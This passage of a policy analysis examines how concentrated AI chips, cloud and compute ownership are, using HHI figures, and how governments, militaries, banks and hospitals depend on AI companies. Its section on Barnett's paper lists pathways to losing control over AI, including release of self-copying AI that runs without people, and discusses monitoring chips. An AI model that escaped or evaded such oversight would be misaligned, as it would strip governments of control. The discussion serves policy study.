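The 83% is a share by value, and it probably exaggerates how much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia's chips, because Google does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on chips it designs itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, measured in "H100-equivalents" after Nvidia's H100 chip. Google's latest TPU, the chip it designs for AI, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate because it ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch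 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Almost 4 million of these came from TPUs, so Google had about a fifth of the world's AI compute without buying it from Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Stead and Hobbs claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control more than two thirds. Given Epoch's 71% total, that would leave about 4% for Meta and Oracle together, although Meta is one of the four largest owners. Epoch's estimate is more credible because it is based on chip sales and company accounts.

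The claim fits cloud spending a little better. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market research firm Synergy that put Amazon at 26% of the $168 billion businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. Their combined share of 61% was slightly lower than the year before. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61%, 62% and then 63% over the three previous years.

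There is no agreed way to measure market share for AI models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI (now part of SpaceX) at the frontier. Developers can also refuse customers. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding software company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with a few days' notice. This hurt Windsurf, but it kept operating by using other models and getting Claude through other suppliers.

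### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A market with a single supplier has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and one with five equal suppliers has an HHI of 5 × 20² = 2,000. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* treats a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

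Synergy's figures are complete enough to calculate the index for cloud services. The three largest companies contribute

26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293

Oracle and Alibaba, at 4% each, add 32 points, and SpaceX adds 9 with its 3%. Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have 2% each and add 12 points between them, and twelve companies with about 1% each add another 12. The total is 1,358. The companies in the remaining tenth of the market are too small to add more than about 10 points. An HHI of about 1,360 is equivalent to a market of seven or eight equal companies and is well below the American threshold. A year earlier, the three leaders alone contributed 1,410.

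Where only the leader's share of a layer is known, the index still falls within a narrow range. Nvidia's 83% contributes 6,889 points, and its rivals could add at most 17² = 289, if one company made all the other sales. For compute ownership, the index has only a known minimum, which assumes that the four companies ranked after Google split their combined 46% evenly.

| Layer | Largest company and its share | HHI |
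|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 to 8,200 |
| AI chip sales | Nvidia, 83% | 6,900 to 7,200 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, 26% | about 1,360 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google, about 25% | at least 1,150 |

The result depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Those shares alone give an HHI of at least 1,800, so a market that looks fairly open worldwide can be highly concentrated in one country. Synergy's total also includes ordinary storage and web hosting, which have little to do with AI.

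The HHI also counts every company as independent, although some of the smaller cloud companies run on the larger ones' machines. Anthropic has 2% of the cloud market but rents nearly all its computers, mainly from Amazon and Google. When two companies with market shares of *a*% and *b*% merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*. Adding Anthropic's share to Amazon's 26% would therefore raise it by 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 points. The Department of Justice would call that a significant increase if it came from a merger.

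### Owners, tenants and landlords

A company can own chips without using them, and use chips without owning them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
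| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI used the most compute, although it owned very little hardware. Google DeepMind used about a third of the compute Google owned. Google's other chips ran products such as search and advertising or served cloud customers, including Anthropic. OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the compute in operation worldwide, and Epoch AI thinks the five developers together probably used less than half.

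OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so those companies could in principle cut it off. Amazon cut off a smaller customer, the social network Parler, in January 2021 over violent posts, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to take it back.

Cloud providers would be more reluctant to drop a frontier developer than they were to drop Parler, because they earn a great deal from it and often own part of it. A developer that was dropped would also have more trouble finding a replacement. Anthropic would need about a million unreserved advanced chips, while Parler needed only some ordinary servers. Developers have reduced this risk by spreading their contracts across providers. Anthropic now also rents from SpaceX, even though SpaceX trains competing models.

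If a developer resists a government order, the government can instead direct the order at the developer's cloud provider, which has buildings in known places and many other businesses to protect. A developer's share of users or revenue does not indicate how well it would withstand this pressure.

### Contracts and shareholdings

The ties between Microsoft and OpenAI show how much a contract can change the balance of power between companies. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, described the terms as of spring 2025. Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue and had access to its intellectual property. Developers who wanted to build on OpenAI's models had to reach them through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could also effectively block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI's board, in turn, could invoke a clause that would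 shut Microsoft out of OpenAI's most advanced technology.

Neither company used its strongest threat. OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Microsoft's power to block the conversion gave it a great deal of leverage in the negotiation, though market share figures had never captured that power.

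Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined such partnerships in January 2025, including those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services. The investor gets much of its investment back as revenue, and switching to another cloud provider becomes expensive for the developer.

Long-term commitments make buyers and suppliers depend on each other. If Anthropic could not pay the roughly $900 billion it has promised for infrastructure, its suppliers would be left with data centres built for a failed customer. They therefore have a reason to help Anthropic in a dispute with a regulator, or at least not to help the regulator. But dependence can also leave a company weak. AI Now found that CoreWeave, in which Nvidia has invested, was deep in debt and almost entirely dependent on large technology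 companies such as Microsoft, which would give it little power to defy anyone.

### Models that nobody can buy

A developer can use a new model for its own research, or give it to chosen partners, long before it goes on sale. During that time the model has no customers and no market share. Compute gives a rough idea of the scale of this hidden activity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its users, so about half went to work that doesn't appear directly in sales figures.

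Officials may not know that a company has an unreleased model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that without reporting rules a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone in government had heard of it. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers. Whether anyone outside the company can check its unreleased models matters more here than how many it has. A developer with a small market share and a secret model could be harder to oversee than a market leader whose models inspectors can test.

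### Why concentration can help governments

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to believe it was too dangerous. The paper assumes a regime in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermined the limit, and let other states verify all this.

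The plan targets training because training is easy to find. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Inspectors could watch the small number of sites large enough for training, but not every building that might hold a few chips.

For governments trying to track AI chips, the concentration of chip manufacturing is what Barnett calls a "governance asset". A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. If chips spread to thousands of small owners, through smuggling or ordinary sales, governments would lose track of them. Barnett therefore wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting from large cloud companies. A competition authority would see this policy as favouring Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

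The paper sets out fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is:

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling (getting more from a model by running it longer); development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |
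| Difficult to reverse | losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; societal dependence and public support; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | tampering with chip monitoring; AI company influence; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The rating for algorithmic progress reflects that nobody can take back a published idea. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slow rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 in two years. At the fast rate it would need about 28, and a limit that inspectors could enforce now would do little to restrict training.

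Dangerous models get the same rating because they are easy to copy. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines. A company that deleted a model would therefore have no way to prove it.

Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, and perhaps to use their own AI systems to win over the public, but rates their influence as reversible and societal dependence as difficult to reverse. That ranking is plausible, since a legislature can change lobbying rules in a year, while a hospital system that has rebuilt its work around AI cannot go back as quickly. These are one researcher's judgements, though, and Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return lie.

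Barnett also marks which pathways could cause or worsen others. For example, company influence could worsen societal dependence and make states more likely to refuse verification. Dependence probably strengthens influence in turn, because a ministry that cannot work without a company's models has a reason to listen to it. If so, influence may be no easier to reverse than dependence, despite their different ratings.

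Barnett's argument undermines the usual inference that companies controlling chips and data centres can resist governments, at least governments with authority over the factories and data centres. ASML's market has the highest possible HHI, yet the company has never been able to sell an EUV machine in China, because the Dutch government would not license the export. Most AI chips are in American data centres, where American officials can inspect them or cut their power. Kenya's government has no such sites to inspect, and the same concentration mostly leaves it with few suppliers to choose from.

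Inspectors with access to a building can count chips and confirm that machines are off, but this does not settle every dispute. A company's control of chips is a poor guide to whether it will win a fight over privacy or consumer protection. A government may also hesitate to switch off a data centre, even when it clearly has the power to, because doing so would disrupt the businesses that rely on it.

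### Is AI a natural monopoly?

How long a company's control lasts depends on how easily rivals can enter. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, this means

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Training fits the description because it is expensive and each answer afterwards is cheap. A leading developer may also use data from its users to improve its model and so attract more users.

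Goldstein and Salib, however, think the cost of duplicating a training run is too small to keep a second company out of the market. They compare a training run of perhaps $1 billion with about $5 billion for answering users' questions and more than $13 billion of revenue at OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to serve the whole market, and two would spend $7 billion between them because each would train its own model.

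That comparison leaves out most research spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was around $17 billion. If half went to research and training, the fixed cost was about $8 billion. If two companies split the same business and each paid that fixed cost, they would spend roughly $25 billion in total, compared with $17 billion for one. By this estimate, AI looks more like a natural monopoly than the essay suggests.

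Its argument about imitation is stronger, because a follower does not have to repeat all the leader's research. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They doubt that user data gives leaders much protection, since developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google invented the design behind today's language models in 2017 and had far more money and computers.

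AI Now argued in 2025 that cheap models such as DeepSeek's do not threaten the companies that own the data centres, because running any model still requires chips. If compute is scarce, the cloud companies profit from the shortage. If models become more efficient, the cloud companies' costs fall and people use AI more. Microsoft and Google can also add AI to office software and search engines that people already use, which a new developer cannot do.

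Some of AI Now's premises now look wrong. It saw little market demand for AI, but spending on cloud infrastructure rose by 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This growth still supports its main point, because so much of the money went to the companies it named. Goldstein and Salib do not really dispute this. Their essay covers only the market for models, and they concede in a footnote that chips, chip making and cloud services look substantially more concentrated. Together, the two accounts suggest that companies renting out computing power hold a more durable position than model developers, whose leads are fragile.

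Goldstein and Salib welcome the imitation of leading AI models, but it is one of the things Barnett fears. If anyone can train last year's best model for a twentieth of the cost, no developer can exploit its customers' dependence for long. But a government that wants to stop a dangerous capability from spreading then has to deal with dozens of companies, some of them abroad, instead of four.

AI developers would still have political power if they competed with each other. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of all activity. Each has $10 trillion of revenue but a profit margin of only 1%, because competition keeps prices down. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful". No government could tolerate all four stopping at once, even though customers of any one company could switch to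 the other three.

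## How far governments and critical services depend on AI companies

A customer of one AI developer can usually switch to another, but switching takes time, and until it is done the customer has to go without the service or use something worse. Two ministries that buy the same model can be in very different positions if only one has a backup system ready, a difference that market shares don't measure.

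### Power as the other side's dependence

The theory behind this comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objected to treating power as something a person or group has, without asking whom they have power over.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

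A government or critical service depends more on an AI company the more it cares about the goals the company helps it reach. It depends less when it can reach those goals in other ways, but alternatives that are expensive or slow to adopt reduce its dependence less. A rival supplier is therefore a weak alternative for a ministry that would need two years to switch to it.

A usually depends on B too, for example for revenue. Emerson defined A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A. If the two depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each can still influence the other a lot. As in Weber's definition, A can have power without using it, so years of smooth service do not show that a ministry is independent of its cloud provider.

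Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable and that there were exactly four ways to even them out. A government that depends on a developer could:

- need the service less, for example by keeping staff who can do the work by hand
- find other suppliers
- make the company want something that only the government can give, such as a large contract or prestige
- join with other governments and negotiate as one customer, so that the company cannot turn to the others

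The weaker side can also change what it wants, so that giving in hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction and noted that it need not alter the dependence. A regulator that drops a testing rule under pressure may come to believe that the rule was unnecessary. An observer would then see two parties in agreement, even though one had exercised the kind of power that Lukes described.

### Putting a figure on dependence

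Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left the exact formula to empirical research. Multiplying the two parts is a simple choice:

exposure = loss per day without the service × days needed to replace it

The company's own loss from withdrawing measures dependence in the other direction, and the difference between the two estimates the power advantage.

Suppose the hypothetical tax authority that runs on a developer's model would lose $2 million a day without it, mostly in uncollected tax, and would need 180 days to get another model working. Its exposure is $360 million. Suppose also that withdrawing the model would cost the developer $80 million in profit on the rest of the contract and another $50 million from customers who no longer trusted it. The table compares this case with two variations.

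| Case | Authority's loss | Developer's loss | Developer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | $360 million | $130 million | $230 million |
| Tested substitute, ready in 10 days | $20 million | $130 million | −$110 million |
| No substitute, but other governments cancel too, costing the developer $500 million instead of $50 million | $360 million | $580 million | −$220 million |

Keeping the substitute ready would remove $340 million of exposure, so it would be worth doing even at $10 million a year. In the last case the authority is as exposed as in the first, but the developer's threat is much less believable.

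The formula assumes that each day of failure causes the same loss, which is rarely true. A payroll system can fail harmlessly for a week if payday is three weeks away, while a drone unit suffers within seconds of a failure. An analyst with enough information should instead add up the expected loss for each day. Money is also a poor measure of some losses, such as deaths.

The agency that would be harmed by losing access to an AI model is often not the agency that regulates the company. For example, a tax authority may need a model that another agency wants to inspect. The tax authority's dependence gives the company influence over the inspector only if tax officials complain to a minister who is able and willing to overrule the inspector.

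### What outsiders can observe

Few ministries have worked out either number, but researchers can look for signs of them.

| What to look for | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a public function that runs on one supplier | Procurement records and audits | Resellers can hide the real supplier |
| Contract length and termination terms | Published contracts | A right to leave means little if leaving takes years |
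| Time to migrate | Earlier migrations of similar systems | An emergency can speed up a move, and custom software can slow it down |
| A tested substitute | Results of drills | An exit plan may never have left the page |
| Who can switch the service off | Contracts, ownership of equipment, the law that binds the supplier | The parties may disagree |

The price of a contract is a poor guide to how much a government depends on an AI company. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to American federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. Spending records would suggest almost no dependence on these companies, although offering a service nearly free is a good way to create dependence.

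### Armed forces

Ukraine's army relies on satellites operated by SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink internet service, is the backbone of Ukraine's drone operations, according to Kullab (2026) in *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces*.

On the night of Tuesday 13 October 2026, new limits took effect without warning on how fast a Starshield terminal could move without losing its connection. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour. Units cancelled missions, and the army warned that some strike drones might be impossible to launch because they take off at high speed. By Thursday a source in the defence ministry said the service was working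 again.

A month later, on 12 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Starshield was again cutting out above 161 kilometres per hour, and that Russian drones had got through because interceptors could not fly fast enough. A SpaceX official said this was false and nothing had changed (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). The Pentagon also denied it, but the limits were in their seventh day on 17 November, according to Костенко (2026, *Пентагон заперечує*).

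Replacing SpaceX's satellite service would probably take years. Ukraine is building its own network, but Altman reports that even Ukrainian officials admit it won't come close to matching SpaceX's.

It remains unclear who gave the order in October to limit Starshield for Ukraine. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that the military and ultimately the president decided on any limits. Administration officials told Axios that they had ordered nothing. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), cites two American officials and a Western one who traced the order to the White House. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave it. Carter (2026), in *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*, reports that the defence secretary,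 Pete Hegseth, pointed to the "terms of service".

Who made the decision affects how much power an index should attribute to SpaceX. If the president did, Ukraine's dependence gave power to Washington, and SpaceX only carried out the order. If Musk did, one company could affect the course of a war, and perhaps also the operations of the Pentagon, which uses Starshield too. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew that conclusion in Carter (2026), *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*. An index that credited SpaceX with all of Ukraine's dependence would be right if Musk made the decision, but badly wrong if the president did.

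It is also unclear whether anyone used the restrictions to obtain anything. Some Ukrainians reportedly believed the aim was to make Kyiv give up territory, but no such demand is publicly known. The episode is strong evidence of dependence but much weaker evidence of power in Dahl's sense.

SpaceX could lose business over the Starlink outage in Ukraine. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, found American allies unhappy about paying for a service that might not work. But other American space companies would bear part of that loss, so it restrains SpaceX less than the total would suggest.

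Armed forces also use language models, and the time needed to replace them varies widely. The Pentagon opened a chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, to about three million staff in December 2025, and by February it had more than a million users. Staff who use a chatbot to draft memos can switch to another in an afternoon, but systems built into operations are harder to replace. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days, while the Pentagon had six months to stop using Claude.

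### Public administration

Civilian government use of AI is growing quickly. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Such counts are a weak measure of dependence because a tool that summarises meetings counts the same as one that helps to decide benefit claims.

The International Criminal Court shows how an ordinary office service can become a means of pressure. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that the sanctioned official had been disconnected but said it had never suspended services to the court itself. In October the court decided to replace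 Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

The pressure on the court came from Washington. American companies risk penalties if they serve people under sanctions, so Microsoft's dependence on its home government affected the court too. Emerson's theory allows for this, since it treats two connected relations as a network in which each affects the other. A ministry that wants to know who can switch off its email therefore has to consider both the supplier and the governments that can give the supplier orders.

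The German state of Schleswig-Holstein provides some of the best evidence on how long it takes a government to leave a major software supplier. In 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in about six months. By December it had also replaced Microsoft's office programs on nearly 80% of its computers outside the tax administration. It expected to save over €15 million a year in licences, against a one-off cost of €9 million in 2026. The state had planned the move for years, and some of the remaining computers still relied on specialised programs that work only with Microsoft's software, so a government that had to leave at short notice would do worse.

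The European Commission turned such concerns into a score in October 2025, for a €180 million purchase of cloud services. Its framework rates a provider from level 0 (exclusive control from outside the EU) to level 4 (full European control) on eight objectives, and weights them:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
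| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

The weighted total can hide a serious weakness in one area. A provider rated level 4 on every objective except law, where it was rated level 0, would score 90%, yet a single order from a foreign government could stop its service. The Commission therefore sets a minimum level for every objective and rejects bids that fall below any of them. The minimums are probably more informative than the total, because a failure in one area can be enough to stop a service.

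### Finance

Banks have dealt with problems caused by shared suppliers for longer than most sectors. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases in Virginia caused an outage of about fifteen hours. It affected thousands of companies, including Lloyds Bank, and the website of Britain's tax authority. Microsoft's cloud failed nine days later after a faulty configuration change, and the Scottish Parliament postponed votes.

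Outages are useful to researchers because suppliers do not choose them and their timing is unrelated to politics. They give a rough estimate of first-day losses but not of how long switching would take, because customers waited for Amazon to fix the fault. The risk analysts CyberCube estimated insured losses from the October outage at between $38 million and $581 million, a range so wide that it mainly shows how poorly anyone measures these losses. Amazon's cloud sales that quarter were still 24% higher than a year earlier. Demand for AI explains much of the growth, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

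The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial firms record their dependence. For each technology supplier that supports an important function, a firm has to report:

- how hard the supplier would be to replace
- whether the firm has an exit plan
- how badly it would suffer if the service stopped
- whether it has identified an alternative

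These entries roughly match the two parts of the exposure formula, but firms mostly choose from categories such as "highly complex" instead of giving days or euros. Firms also assess their own exit plans and have little reason to admit that a plan is bad.

European supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In November 2025 they designated nineteen, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the large cloud companies, and the register may then show a dependence on the cloud company instead.

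Supervisors can inspect a designated provider. If it refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months, or about 0.5% of annual turnover in total. Their recommendations do not bind the provider, but as a last resort national authorities can order banks to stop using it. This threat is weakest against the providers banks depend on most, because banks that cannot switch would suffer more than the provider.

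Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury may designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and regulators can then set requirements and gather information. The rules took effect in January 2025. When a committee of MPs examined the regime a year later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, even after the Amazon outage. The delay may have been ordinary caution, but it shows that a government can identify dependence without acting on it.

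A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that three suppliers accounted for 44% of the AI models British financial firms bought from outside, up from 18% in 2022. Firms could not reverse that rise as quickly through ordinary migration to other suppliers. But the figure is a share of reported uses, which counts a fraud detector and a marketing tool equally, so it is a starting point for finding the important cases.

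### Health and energy

Hospitals seem to lose more than banks when shared software fails. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, including $1.94 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking. No AI company caused this failure, but hospitals that build their records and scheduling around AI services could be exposed in the same way.

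Contracts give some sense of how long a health service commits itself to a supplier. In 2023, NHS England hired the American data company Palantir to connect hospital records. The contract is worth up to £330 million over up to seven years, and NHS England can leave after about three. That option will be harder to use if hospitals have rebuilt their daily work around the system by then.

Energy is different because grid operators mostly run their control rooms on their own machines, and AI companies depend on the grid for electricity. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency. Data centres can still disrupt the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia made sixty data centres switch to their own generators almost simultaneously, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand and forced the operators to cut generation quickly to keep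 the grid stable.

### Interchangeable and open models

Competition between models works against this dependence. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, sends easier code reviews to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and harder ones to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. In DoorDash's tests, the two together performed better and cost less than the Claude models it had used before. A company that already uses models from two developers has a tested substitute for at least some of the work each one does.

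Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can reduce this dependence further. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers without a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, and Alibaba cannot switch them off. Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that China's frontier models were about seven months behind America's, so a ministry that fell back on one would lose less than a year of progress in most uses.

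Open models create their own kind of dependence, according to the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compares Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, read this as a warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's foreword gives that time and cost for the Huawei and ZTE equipment. For AI models that companies have adapted and built into other products, it describes months of work.

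The evidence from the companies supports the shorter estimate. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had a reason to make switching sound easy, because the investigators disapproved of these models. It is also a technology company with many engineers, so a small water utility would probably need longer.

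Finding the models may take longer than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an outside developer recognised it. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the past year, but researchers cannot tell from download counts which copies ended up in a hospital's software. The share of a function running on one supplier is therefore the least reliable sign of dependence for open models.

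Dependence also means something different for downloaded models, because the developer cannot threaten to withdraw them. It can stop releasing new versions or charge for them, and the chairs' report mentions new licences for large commercial users and reports that Beijing has considered restricting access abroad. A customer cut off from new versions would keep a working model that slowly fell behind, a much smaller loss per day than Ukraine's. The chairs also worry about hidden flaws in the models, which a measure based on withdrawal does not capture.

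The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A ban may be justified on security grounds, but it would also remove some of the best substitutes for American closed models. In the ranking the committees reviewed, the highest American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Federal agencies would depend more on a few American developers, unless the American open-weight programme the chairs also recommend produced good alternatives first.

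An agency that replaces a developer's paid service with a downloaded model depends less on that developer, but it usually rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run the model. It still depends on its cloud provider unless it owns enough hardware to run the model itself.

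## How far national economies depend on AI companies

A government that owned all its own computers could still depend on AI companies for investment, jobs and taxes, and this dependence is the source of the companies' structural power.

### Lindblom and Strange

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in 1977, in *Politics and Markets*, where he wrote of the "privileged position of business". The argument runs in four steps:

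1. Voters punish governments for unemployment and falling incomes.
2. Private companies make most decisions about investment and hiring.
3. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they can rarely order it to invest, so they have to offer conditions it likes.
4. Officials therefore learn which policies put investors off, and avoid them before any company has objected.

If a new tax makes data centres unprofitable, each company builds fewer for its own reasons, without needing to threaten anyone or agree on a plan, and the minister gets the blame. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* describes this position in the economy as one of two sources of business power in Lindblom's account. The other was the ability of business to shape what citizens want, which is close to Lukes's third face of power.

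Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, applied the idea across borders. She defined structural power as the ability to shape the arrangements within which others have to operate, including production, finance and knowledge. A company that can build in any of ten countries makes their governments compete for its investment. Babic and colleagues, who take up Strange's argument, add that companies also depend on states to provide security and enforce property rights.

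Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, Germany, as an example of Lindblom's argument. Tesla built most of the factory under provisional permits and got final approval only in March 2022. But German law lets any company apply for such permits, so it is hard to tell whether officials gave Tesla special treatment.

### Public attention and hidden influence

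Business does not always have a privileged position, since it often loses. American Affairs describes a study by the political scientist Mark Smith of well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offered an explanation in a 2011 book on corporate takeover rules. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes him as writing that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians leave it to the managers who understand it. Once voters care, politicians have a reason to defy those managers. Ten years later, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) thought that business had changed but that quiet politics was alive and well.

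Smith's study can't show whether structural power exists, because it covers only issues that advanced far enough for the Chamber to take a position. Researchers can measure how much each country would lose if the companies invested elsewhere, then check whether officials treat the companies more leniently where the loss would be larger. Culpepper's work suggests starting with rules that get little public attention.

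### AI investment and growth

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%. In August, *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported an estimate that AI accounted for about a third of growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, estimated that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points* (2026). That would be 38% of the third quarter's growth.

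These figures overstate what the country would lose if the investment stopped, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP counts spending on home production:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million and GDP rises by $40 million. The economist Menzie Chinn applied this accounting to the revised third-quarter data in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), and found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

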